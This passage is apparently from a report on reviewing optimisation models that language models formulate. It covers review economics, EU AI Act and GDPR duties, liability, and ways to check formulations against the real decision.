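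The final consideration is whether the reviewer could detect an error. In *From Large Language Models and Optimization to Decision Optimization CoPilot* (2023), Wasserkrug, Boussioux and colleagues asked the ChatGPT of the time to model two problems, where to site vaccination clinics and how to plan radiotherapy. Given precise descriptions, it wrote a correct model in four out of five attempts at each. One faulty attempt left out a term that adjusted the demand for vaccination, and the other used a nonlinear objective when asked for a linear one. The researchers thought a novice modeller would struggle to spot either mistake.

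Current language models are much stronger, but their errors aren't necessarily easier to find. Lu and colleagues trained PEARL to run its own code and revise it in response to the solver's messages. This removed many crashes and formatting failures, so wrong objective values made up a larger share of the remaining failures. A reviewer of such a tool will see fewer errors, but a higher proportion of them will be silent.

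### Matching the answers to an arrangement

| Arrangement | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Automatic use | The harm is small and reversible, the tool has handled similar problems well, and someone would soon notice a bad plan |
| Sampled review | Each plan can do little harm, but the model runs often or the problem is less familiar |
| Approval of every plan | The harm is serious, there is time to check, and a person who knows the operation could see the error in the plan |
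| Expert review of the formulation | The harm is serious, and either the error would not show in the plan or nobody will have time to check each one |
| No use of the tool | The harm is severe or irreversible, and nobody available could detect an error in time |

An organisation can combine these arrangements. The clinics' supplier might have a specialist check the model's formulation once, ask the supply manager to approve any plan that cuts insulin deliveries, and look at a few bandage deliveries each month.

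An expert review covers later plans only if the formulation stays the same. Some organisations will keep one checked model and feed it new data, so they need a new review only when someone changes the model or its code. If the language model writes a new formulation for every request, a review of an earlier plan is little evidence about the current one.

Reviewing a random sample of plans shows roughly how often they are wrong. The tool's own uncertainty might help to pick out extra plans for review, though the evidence is mixed. Astorga, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs*, built a tool that explores alternative formulations as branches of a tree, and suggest that greater diversity among the formulations may predict failure. When they grouped problems by difficulty, the group with the most diversity had the lowest accuracy (29%,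 against 68% for easy problems). But when they grouped them by type, mixed-integer problems had by far the most diversity and close to the highest accuracy. Diverse formulations are a reason to review a plan, but it would be risky to skip review just because the formulations agree.

### When review is worth its cost

These answers will sometimes leave the choice open, and then a rough calculation helps. Review pays when

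p × d × L > c + f × (1 − p) × k

Here p is the chance that the plan is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong plan, and L is the loss that a wrong plan would cause. Each review costs c. The reviewer also rejects a fraction f of the sound plans, and each false alarm costs k. The left side is therefore the average loss that review prevents, and the right side is the average cost of review.

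As an illustration, suppose that 5% of plans are wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of those, and a wrong plan loses 200,000. A review costs 400, the reviewer rejects 10% of sound plans, and each of those rejections costs 1,000. On average, reviewing a plan then prevents a loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × 200,000 = 6,000 and costs 400 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 1,000 = 495. The table shows the effect of changing one of these numbers.

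| Illustrative case | Loss prevented | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| L = 200,000 and d = 0.6 | 6,000 | 495 |
| L = 5,000 and d = 0.6 | 150 | 495 |
| L = 200,000 and d = 0.05 | 500 | 495 |

If reviewers catch 60% of wrong plans, review saves more than it costs on average once a wrong plan would lose more than 16,500. If the loss would be 200,000, review is still worth its cost when only about one plan in 240 is wrong, so a more reliable tool doesn't by itself remove the case for reviewing decisions where a mistake would be expensive.

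A poor detection rate weakens that case far more. The reviewer who catches 5% of errors produces a net gain of only 5. A specialist who charged ten times as much per review (4,000) and caught 60% would produce a net gain of 1,905.

L depends on what the reviewer examines. At a loss of 5,000 per plan, approving each weekly plan costs more than it saves. But if a fault in the formulation would go unnoticed for 20 weeks, catching it at the start prevents a loss of 100,000, and a single review of the formulation is worth 3,000 on average.

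A second reviewer adds less than the first. Once one reviewer has passed a plan, the chance that it is wrong falls from 5% to about 2.3%. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would prevent a loss of about 2,700 at a cost of about 500, so the second review is still worthwhile. But two colleagues who have the same training and see the same screen will tend to miss the same errors, in which case the second review may achieve almost nothing.

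Nobody knows p or d exactly, and a benchmark score is a poor guide to p for a planner's own problems. A sensible approach is to try a high and a low value of each, and gather better evidence only if the answer changes. L should include only the loss that a correction could still prevent, which may be small once the vans have left.

A more serious problem is that the rule averages losses, which makes little sense when the loss is a life. In the first case above, one plan in 50 is wrong and still gets past the reviewer. If such a plan could leave a patient without insulin, this level of review may be unacceptable even though it saves many times what it costs. Where the law requires human review, that duty applies regardless of the calculation.

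### What the developers of these tools advise

Wasserkrug and colleagues give the most explicit advice on when to involve an expert. They propose a "copilot" that would discuss a problem with a manager, then build and solve the optimisation model in the background. They say the manager stays responsible for the decision and, in high-stakes cases, should have an optimisation modeller review the model. In very high-risk cases, they suggest it may be better for the manager to hire a modeller, who can use the copilot to work faster, than to use the copilot directly.

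This advice is sound but incomplete. The last part is a useful reminder that "no use" by a manager doesn't rule out use by a specialist. But Wasserkrug and colleagues don't say where high stakes end and very high risk begins, and they say little about how familiar the problem is or how much time the manager has.

Developers of more recent tools also ask for human checks. Astorga and colleagues want institutions to ensure human oversight and expert validation before anyone uses such a tool in a critical application. Lu and colleagues say that all of PEARL's outputs need human interpretation and validation before real-world use, and that their results don't show that current agents are ready to make critical decisions alone. They worry that convincing but incorrect code could give users, especially non-experts, a false sense of reliability. StarOR runs several automatic checks, including tests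 with altered inputs, but Li and colleagues call these "safeguards rather than correctness guarantees". They recommend that StarOR's users log the formulation and the solver's output, and that domain experts review both before anyone acts on the plan.

These statements deserve some weight, since developers have little to gain by playing down their own tools. But they appear in short passages on limitations or social impact, and none comes with a test of whether the recommended review works. They are also in tension with the tools' purpose. Lu and colleagues hope to lower the expertise barrier that keeps people from using optimisation, and Astorga and colleagues want domain experts to be able to use it without deep knowledge of it. If every important use still needs a specialist, the tools save specialists time rather than replace them.

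The developers also disagree about who the expert should be. Li and colleagues ask for domain experts, such as a supply manager who knows the clinics. Wasserkrug and colleagues argue that people without training in optimisation cannot be expected to validate a formulation, and they criticised ChatGPT for asking a business user to confirm its mathematics. The modeller may not know that C needs two sources, and the supply manager may not notice a reversed inequality, so the two should probably review the formulation together when the decision is serious.

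### Planning without a specialist in between

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models can help planners understand supply-chain tools and interact with them "without human-in-the-loop". This seems at first to argue against human review, because the phrase usually means that plans take effect without anyone's approval.

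Their complaint, however, is about the delay when planners have to call on data scientists or technology providers to explain a result or change the tool. The human they want to remove is therefore most likely this intermediary. The planner would still decide, but within minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. Three of the four researchers had earlier helped to build OptiGuide, which answers plain-language questions about an optimiser's results. In *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization*, Li, Mellou and colleagues (2023) tested it on the placement of servers in Microsoft's cloud supply chain.

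The risk depends on what the planner does with the tool. Asking why South sends 20 units to C doesn't change the plan, although a wrong answer could still mislead the planner. If the planner asks the tool to relax the rule about C, the formulation changes, and the specialist who would have been most likely to notice a mistake is no longer there. Under the cost rule, removing the specialist lowers c, which includes the cost of delay, but may also lower d.

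Lokad (2025), which sells its own supply-chain software, criticises the idea of democratising these tools and sees validation as the central difficulty. *What if you could cut a week’s worth of supply chain analysis*, a sympathetic account from MIT Sloan Executive Education that advertises a course taught by Simchi-Levi, concedes that verifying complex AI-generated models needs further research and advises companies to put safeguards in place. Until that research exists, it seems reasonable to let planners question a model freely, but to have a specialist check changes to its constraints when the stakes are high.

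### Whether reviewers can do what the rules assume

All this advice assumes that a competent reviewer will find the errors. Ben Green disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that, on the available evidence, people often cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also argued that such policies do harm by lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results.

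With the illustrative numbers, an agency that believes its reviewer catches 60% of wrong plans expects the errors that get through to cost 0.05 × 0.4 × 200,000 = 4,000 per plan. If the reviewer really catches 5%, those errors cost 9,500 per plan. Because of this false security, the agency might adopt a tool it would have refused had it known the real cost.

One reply to Green is that much of the evidence concerns people judging predictions, such as the risk scores used in courts, and nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Someone reviewing a formulation can look up whether C must get 10 units from each depot and check that the formulation matches. This reply is good for specialists who read formulations, but much weaker for a planner who sees only the finished plan. Astorga and colleagues warn that even formulations become harder to verify as they grow.

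There is a little direct evidence about specialists. Astorga and colleagues had an optimisation expert review their tool's formulations of 18 problems. The expert judged two of them wrong even though their objective values matched the reference, so the review found errors that the automatic check had missed. In two other cases, the expert accepted a formulation whose objective value differed slightly from the reference. The expert may have missed an error, or the reference answer may have been wrong. The exercise can't be used to estimate d because it covered so few problems and nobody checked the expert's judgments.

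Reviewers plausibly catch more errors when they have enough time, information and authority, but this does not refute Green's main point, because a policy that merely requires a reviewer guarantees none of these conditions.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. A private carrier faces no such review, but before relying on its dispatchers' approval, it could give them some plans with known errors and count how many errors they catch.

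## Legal duties that remain with the user

A carrier can choose whether to test its dispatchers with faulty plans, but an organisation must meet its legal duties even when it buys a tool from a supplier. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the **provider**, who develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, from the **deployer**. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* quotes the Act's definition of a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A hospital that buys rostering software is normally a deployer.

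Several of the rules don't apply yet.

| Rule | Subject | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Fully automated decisions about people | Applies since 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The same subject in UK law | Applies since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff knowledge of AI | Applies, reworded in July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversight and deployers' duties for high-risk systems | **Not yet**: from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
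| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm from defective products, including software | **Not yet**: for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Article 4 covers every AI system, however low the risk. Its current wording requires deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level (amending regulation, reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

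### Whether an optimiser is an "AI system"

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's preamble, excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". This may exclude a solver that turns stock figures into a delivery plan, even if it otherwise seems to fit the definition.

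The European Commission issued guidance on what counts as an AI system in February 2025 and adopted a final version in July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from the definition systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate well-established optimisation methods. The Commission reasons that these systems can infer but don't go beyond "basic data processing". One of its examples is satellite software that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth.

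This wording mainly concerns software that makes optimisation more efficient, so it is narrower than an exemption for all optimisers. It doesn't directly address a model that assigns staff to work on Christmas Day. The same guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* also objects that the Commission excludes mathematical optimisation while accepting that an AI system's objective may be to optimise a cost function. That objection is weaker, because having an objective is only one of seven elements in the definition.

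A model written by people and run by a conventional solver is therefore probably outside the Act, mainly because of recital 12. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The Commission gives language models as examples of AI, so a tool that uses one to turn a planner's request into a formulation, and then returns a plan, is almost certainly an AI system. Having an ordinary solver solve the formulation shouldn't change that.

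It is hard to say whether the Act applies to a formulation that a language model wrote once and a specialist then checked. The organisation now feeds it new data each month without running a language model. The Commission's definition covers building a system as well as using it, and people alone did not write these rules, which suggests that the Act applies. But a specialist who has checked and adopted every line has arguably made the rules human ones, and it would also be odd to regulate two identical formulations differently because of who drafted them. The case against applying the Act seems stronger if the specialist really did the check, so a record of that review could matter legally.

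### Which uses are high-risk

The Act's most demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are either regulated products and their safety components, such as some medical software (Annex I), or systems whose provider intends them for a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for Annex III. The draft appeared in May and was open for comment until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), so the details may change.

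| Area | High-risk in the draft | Outside the category in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Staff scheduling | Giving the most important shifts to workers with the best ratings and punctuality | Assigning tasks by availability and required qualifications |
| Emergency dispatch | Recommending how to allocate crews to contain a wildfire | Scheduling medical appointments |
| Infrastructure | Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing anything |

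Annex III of the EU AI Act covers decisions that affect the terms of someone's work. In its draft, the European Commission interprets these to include refusing leave or significantly changing regular hours. A roster that uses only availability and qualifications could therefore still be high-risk if it moves nurses from days to nights. Choosing lunch breaks within a shift would not be enough to make it high-risk. The draft also includes systems that assign doctors or teachers to public posts after a competitive exam. Assigning people to posts in this way is a standard optimisation problem.

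A system that recommends emergency dispatch decisions is high-risk, even if staff make the final decision. The Commission would exempt a system that only interprets weather data before a likely emergency, for analysts and a commander to evaluate. An optimiser usually does more than interpret data, because its output is the allocation itself.

The essential-services category concerns whether a person qualifies for public benefits and services, and whether an authority grants or denies them. A model that divides home-care hours among named applicants would plausibly fall within it, but one that sets how many boxes each clinic receives does not assess any person.

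Systems used in infrastructure are harder to classify. The draft excludes tools that merely optimise cost or efficiency, and includes safety components only when a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. Two months later, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, added a binding rule that excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation from the definition of safety components and includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. A power-station model that counts idle units as reserve might fall into the second group, even if its owner bought it to save fuel.

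The clinics' delivery model probably falls outside all the Annex III categories, although a missed insulin delivery could kill someone. The list is exhaustive, so an organisation can't conclude that a system is safe to run without review just because it isn't listed.

Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because human oversight is a duty that follows from that classification. Narrow exemptions exist for tasks such as preparatory work, but a provider can't claim one simply by requiring human approval. This is stricter than the US personnel agency's view that independent review can stop an output from being the principal basis of a decision.

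Under Article 25, a user can also become a provider if it changes the purpose of an existing system so that the system becomes high-risk. An ambulance service might do this by building a dispatch planner on a general-purpose chatbot. The Omnibus then requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless the original provider clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The ambulance service should therefore read the chatbot's terms before building, because it might take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to meet them.

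### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. National Law Review reports that the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Older systems generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. However, datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

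Article 14 mainly tells providers what to build. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
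- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

It is easy to let a supply manager override a plan, since they can always change a shipment, but harder to help them detect anomalies, because a silent failure may look normal on a screen that shows only the shipments and their cost. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", however, and doesn't expressly require the provider to display the constraints. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective.

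Article 14 does not require a person to approve every plan. Oversight by a person on the loop can satisfy the article if that arrangement suits the risk. The article expressly requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must confirm the identification.

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out deployers' duties. A hospital that uses a high-risk rostering system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act specifies, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell staff and their representatives before it introduces the system, and it must inform anyone about whom the system makes or helps make decisions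 that it is being used.

The hospital must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This wording suits statistical prediction better than optimisation. A list of this month's nurses can be representative and still give one of them the wrong qualification, so meeting this duty may not prevent binding errors.

Finally, deployers must keep the system-generated logs they control for at least six months. Buyers should check whether these logs include the formulation and its data, because a record of who opened which screen would not help anyone reconstruct a faulty plan.

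### When approval counts as a human decision

Data protection law applies to any software that processes personal data, whether or not it counts as an AI system. The clinics' delivery plan contains no personal data, but a roster or a waiting list does.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article as part of a separate package on data law.

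If a nurse successfully challenges the six night shifts an optimised roster gives her, someone else has to work them. A reviewer who can only edit her line of the roster may break the rest-time rule for a colleague, so effective intervention usually means changing a constraint and solving the model again.

Having someone sign each decision does not always avoid Article 22, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court of Justice set a limit in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score on a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that the lender had taken the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender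 would usually be unable to explain the score and the agency would not have to.

The judgment concerned a credit score that one organisation passed to another, and the Court didn't define how heavily the second must rely on the score for the ruling to apply. Extending the ruling to optimisation models therefore requires further argument. But an optimisation model's plan already states who gets what, while a credit score leaves the lender a decision to make. A council that approves nearly every allocation from a supplier's model would have trouble arguing that the model's output was only advice.

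In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The new rules allow more automated decisions than the old Article 22 did, but set tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People still have the right to receive information about a decision, obtain human intervention and challenge the outcome. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

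Under either law, the safest evidence that a person made the decision is that the reviewer had the information and authority to reach a different one, and sometimes did. A very low override rate could mean that reviewers approve plans without checking them, or that the plans are good. Testing reviewers with plans that contain planted errors would help to show which.

### Who pays when a plan causes harm

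The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including cloud software. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Member states must implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether they covered stand-alone software.

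Suppliers will therefore be more exposed to liability. Suppose a faulty model formulation leaves a patient without insulin, and the supply manager also misses the error. The manager's mistake would not reduce what a liable supplier owes the patient, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction for the fault of a third party. The supplier also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, but it may be able to recover part of the money from the manager's employer afterwards.

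The directive gives the user much less, because only natural persons can claim, and mainly for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. A carrier that loses 200,000 through bad routing must rely on its contract with the supplier. The user remains liable for careless use under national law. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal for EU rules on AI liability in 2025.

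Some users may also count as manufacturers, since the directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A private hospital that uses a language model to write an optimisation model, and then runs it, might be the optimisation model's manufacturer. Courts haven't yet had to decide this, but the possibility is a reason to keep the same evidence of testing that a supplier would.

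### The reviewer as a crumple zone

None of these rules prevents an organisation from blaming the person who approved the plan. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's metaphor, a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

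In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open, but the indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Investigators found faults in design and training, yet the operators' errors became a large part of the public explanation. The word "optimal" can mislead a reviewer much as that light misled the operators, because it means only that a solution is optimal for the model as written.

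Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents, so it can't establish how often this happens. Reviewers are also sometimes at fault, for example when they approve a plan without opening it. The law gives reviewers some protection. Article 26 places its duties on the organisation, and employers commonly have to compensate people injured by their staff's carelessness. But these rules don't stop an employer from dismissing the reviewer, or a professional body from opening an inquiry.

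A fair test of whether a reviewer is at fault is whether a competent person with the same screen, time and authority would probably have caught the error. If reviewers in a trial find only 5% of planted errors, it makes little sense to blame a reviewer for missing a real one. Managers who saw the trial results and still relied on that review are more to blame.

A buyer can use its contract to require the supplier to disclose the problem sizes and data formats it tested, give notice before changing the underlying language model, and hand over each formulation with its data. The contract can also set out who pays for which failures. The Commission's draft guidelines note that infrastructure operators may contractually require suppliers to meet the high-risk standards. No such clause removes the deployer's own duties under Article 26. Inside the organisation, a reviewer's written role should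 state which errors they are expected to find and confirm that they may reject a plan without penalty.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), argues that deployers need evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate problems. For an optimiser, this evidence should include the original request, the formulation, the data, the solver's output, what the reviewer saw and how long they had. If the reviewer missed an error, a log that contains only a name, a time and the word "approved" may make matters worse for them, because it proves that they signed but leaves out anything that would explain why they missed it.

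The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. Under the new directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with an outer limit of ten years, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its formulations after six months could lose its best evidence against the supplier, and its reviewer could lose the only proof that the screen never showed the missing constraint.

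## Checking the formulation against the real problem

A missing constraint is easiest to find before anyone solves the model, because no finished plan exists yet to make the model look right. Correcting it may take only one line. The reviewer writes down what the real decision requires, restates the formulation in plain words, and lists every requirement it leaves out.

### Writing down the decision

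The written record should come first, because a reviewer who starts from the model's constraints may check each one and never ask what is absent. For the clinics' supplier, it could fit on one page:

- **Decision:** how many units each depot sends to each clinic this week.
- **People affected:** patients and staff at the three clinics, depot staff and drivers.
- **Rules that may never be broken:** C gets at least 10 units from each depot, and 10 of South's 50 units stay in store for emergencies.
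- **Source of each number:** Monday's stock count, the clinics' orders and the carrier's current price list.

Listing the people affected also shows whom to ask. A nurse at clinic A may know that its refrigerator holds only 35 units. The reviewer should keep unbreakable rules separate from preferences, since a solver will never break a constraint, however much money that would save.

Professional developers of optimisation models find this stage hard. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 of them in the United States about real projects in fields such as healthcare, logistics and defence. The researchers identified six stages: eliciting the problem, processing data, developing the model, implementing it in code, validating it and deploying it. Developers moved back and forth between these stages, and some spent about 70% of their time on data. Automated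 formulation mainly speeds up the modelling and coding.

The developers' clients rarely began with a clear problem. They described their goals loosely, sometimes in contradictory terms, and the relevant knowledge was spread among managers, engineers and end users who each saw only part of the operation. An analyst in transportation said that "99% of the time" the first model lacked something the customer needed. The customer would say that a plan was impossible because it broke a rule, and the analyst would reply that nobody had mentioned that rule. The 99% is a figure of speech, but the other interviewees described the same pattern.

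People also forget things that matter to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list their objectives in choosing a business school, then to tick the relevant ones on a list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 on average, but their own lists had covered only 6.0 of these, and 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. The printed list may have suggested some concerns that hadn't influenced them, but that can't easily explain why they missed objectives they ranked so highly.

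The study was about objectives, but people probably forget constraints in the same way. It therefore makes sense for the supply manager to write a list from memory and then check it for gaps against last year's complaints, contracts and overrides.

### Using a language model to find gaps

A language model can also suggest items for the list. Simon and Siebert tested how well one does this in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, published in the journal *Decision Analysis*. They took six published sets of objectives that experts had developed for organisational or policy decisions, such as how to evacuate large buildings. GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, then drafted objectives for the same decisions, once from a simple prompt and once from a prompt that explained what makes a good set.

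The two researchers rated each draft from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and authors of the original papers reviewed the ratings.

| Property | Median score |
|---|---|
| Understandable | 6.25 |
| Controllable, measurable, operational | 5 each |
| Essential, nonredundant | 3 each |
| Complete, decomposable | 2.75 each |
| Concise | 2 |

Most individual objectives were reasonable, but the sets left out important concerns and repeated others. The drafts for building evacuation omitted the risk to rescuers. Many drafts also included means objectives, which matter only because they serve something else. The language model's list for automated driving, for example, included a short response time, which matters mainly for safety. An optimisation model that rewarded both response time and safety would count part of the safety benefit twice.

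The detailed prompt included an explicit instruction to leave out means objectives, yet it raised only 15 of the 54 scores and lowered six. Hunter reports in *Human Expertise Improves AI Decision Quality* that combining step-by-step reasoning with a round of expert criticism and revision worked better.

The drafts were closest to complete for energy decisions in the US Department of Defense, where the experts had taken their objectives from public documents. This is consistent with language models doing best where the relevant knowledge is already published, although six cases are too few to establish this.

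Simon and Siebert report similar results with larger language models of the time, but all the models are now old. The researchers also used the experts' sets as the benchmark without scoring them, so the study doesn't measure how far the drafts fell short of expert work. Ralph Keeney, who developed the method behind the nine properties, judged two of the drafts "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for a serious analysis. Once the supply manager has written a list, a draft like this is useful as a reminder of what the list might be missing, though a person still has to remove the duplicates.

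### Reading the model back

The reviewer next rewrites each part of the formulation as an ordinary sentence and matches it to the written record. These are some lines from the clinic model.

| In the model | In plain words | In the written record |
|---|---|---|
| nA | Units North sends to A this week | Single units, as in A's order |
| nA + sA = 40 | A gets exactly 40 units | A's order |
| nC ≥ 10 | C gets at least 10 units from North | The two-depot rule |
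| sA + sB + sC ≤ 50 | South may ship all 50 of its units | **Conflict:** 10 units stay in reserve |
| 8sC in the objective | Each unit from South to C adds 8 to the cost | The carrier's price list |

The reviewer should match each line of the model to the record to find constraints that the tool invented, such as a limit of two clinics per depot. The reviewer should also match the record to the model to find missing rules, and list these separately. Here that list contains South's emergency reserve, and changing 50 to 40 in the stock constraint fixes the model.

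The objective needs the same check. The clinic model adds up delivery costs but has no term for late arrival, so lateness has a weight of zero. If the supplier cares about lateness, it belongs on the list of missing items.

The reviewer should read back the code that will run, because it can omit a constraint that the written formulation contains. This takes less work than a reviewer might expect from the number of variables. In a model with 40 depots, one line can limit every depot's shipments to its stock. The reviewer reads that line once, checks that it applies to all 40 depots, and compares the stock figures with their source, which would reveal data attached to the wrong part of the model.

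### Who can check which part

A domain expert, such as the supply manager, can check the units, the sources, the plain-language rules and the list of missing items. An optimisation specialist has to confirm that these rules match the mathematics and that the constraints together have the intended effect.

For example, an engineer who reads a plain-language description of the power-station formula could notice that it counts idle units as reserve. It takes a specialist to spot that the van-routing rule allows two separate loops, because the rule's plain-language description sounds right to a dispatcher.

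The developers whom Lawless and colleagues interviewed also relied on domain experts to judge whether a model captured the real decision. Much of their own checking consisted of informal "sniff tests", in which they judged whether the results looked plausible. Showing a proposed plan to the people who would use it often revealed rules that nobody had mentioned. One consultant went further and wrote separate programs to check the data and the solutions.

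Without solving the model, a reviewer can sketch a few plans by hand and ask the supply manager whether each would be acceptable. One plan might have South supply all of C's units, and another might leave South's store empty by Friday. If the manager rejects a plan, the model should contain a constraint that forbids it.

Participants in the study warned against trusting polished outputs that rest on flawed assumptions. The consultant worried that people without training would use a language model and end up "getting the wrong answer and not know it".

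The interviews are good evidence of how models go wrong but not of how often. Six of the 15 participants were doctoral students, six came through personal connections, and none were managers or end users. The researchers also didn't measure how many errors any check caught, so the case for a read-back rests on reasoning and professional habit.

### Objectives and weights as value choices

A formulation can fully match the written record and still rest on a choice that someone affected would dispute. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that writing an objective always involves value judgements, because someone decides which goals count and how much.

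Suppose South's stock falls to 30 units, with no reserve, so the depots have 90 units for clinics that need 100. No plan can now meet the requirement that each clinic gets exactly what it needs. If the modeller only changes "exactly" to "at most", the cheapest plan sends C the 20 units required by the two-depot rule and sends the other clinics nothing. So the modeller also requires both depots to ship everything they have, and the supplier must now decide which clinics get less than they need.

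| Objective | A (needs 40) | B (needs 30) | C (needs 30) | Cost | Largest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 40 | 30 | 20 | 450 | 33% |
| Smallest possible largest cut | 36 | 27 | 27 | 479 | 10% |

Both objectives are defensible. The first saves 29, which the supplier could spend on other care, but C bears the whole shortage only because it is the most expensive clinic to reach. The second cuts every clinic by 10%. A planner who asked a tool to "share the shortage fairly" might get cuts of an equal percentage or an equal number of units, which are also different plans.

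The supplier could combine the two aims by minimising

cost + w × (largest cut, in percentage points)

Here w is the amount the supplier would pay to reduce the largest cut by one point. If w is below 0.9, the cheapest plan is best. If w is above 2.1, the plan with equal cuts is best. Between those values, the best plan gives A all 40 units and the others 25 each, at a cost of 465. A specialist can calculate these thresholds but can't determine mathematically what w should be. The person accountable for the clinics should choose it, and the written record should include who chose it and why.

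Treating a value as a constraint rather than as part of the objective can also change the result. Laufer and colleagues point out that when a value is a constraint, an optimal solution often provides only the required minimum. In the cheapest plan above, C gets exactly 10 units from each depot, and sending more would not improve the plan's score. The researchers also contrast a private transport company that maximises profit while providing a required level of access with a public agency that maximises access within a budget. Both models include access and money, but the resulting services for poor neighbourhoods could be very different.

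Every way of sharing out supplies arguably involves such choices, and a model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage over a manager's unspoken habits, but only if someone reads the objective. Laufer and colleagues also note that a suitable choice of objective and constraints can make any decision "optimal", so calling a plan optimal isn't enough to justify cutting C's supply.

### Tools that explain a model

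Some tools can do part of the read-back. OptiChat, described by Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025), in *OptiChat*, starts from the code of a model that an expert has written. It describes the model in ordinary language and then answers questions about it. Its developers group these into five types:

- diagnosing why no feasible plan exists;
- retrieving data or results;
- measuring how sensitive the best value is to small changes in the data;
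- testing a specific change ("what if?");
- explaining why the plan doesn't do something else ("why not?").

OptiChat answers a "why not" question by adding a constraint that forces the alternative and solving the model again. Suppose the supply manager asks why South doesn't supply all of C's 30 units. In the corrected model, where South may ship only 40 units, OptiChat should find that no such plan is feasible. If that model lacked the two-depot rule, OptiChat should find a feasible plan that costs 550. A manager who knows the rule would then realise it is missing.

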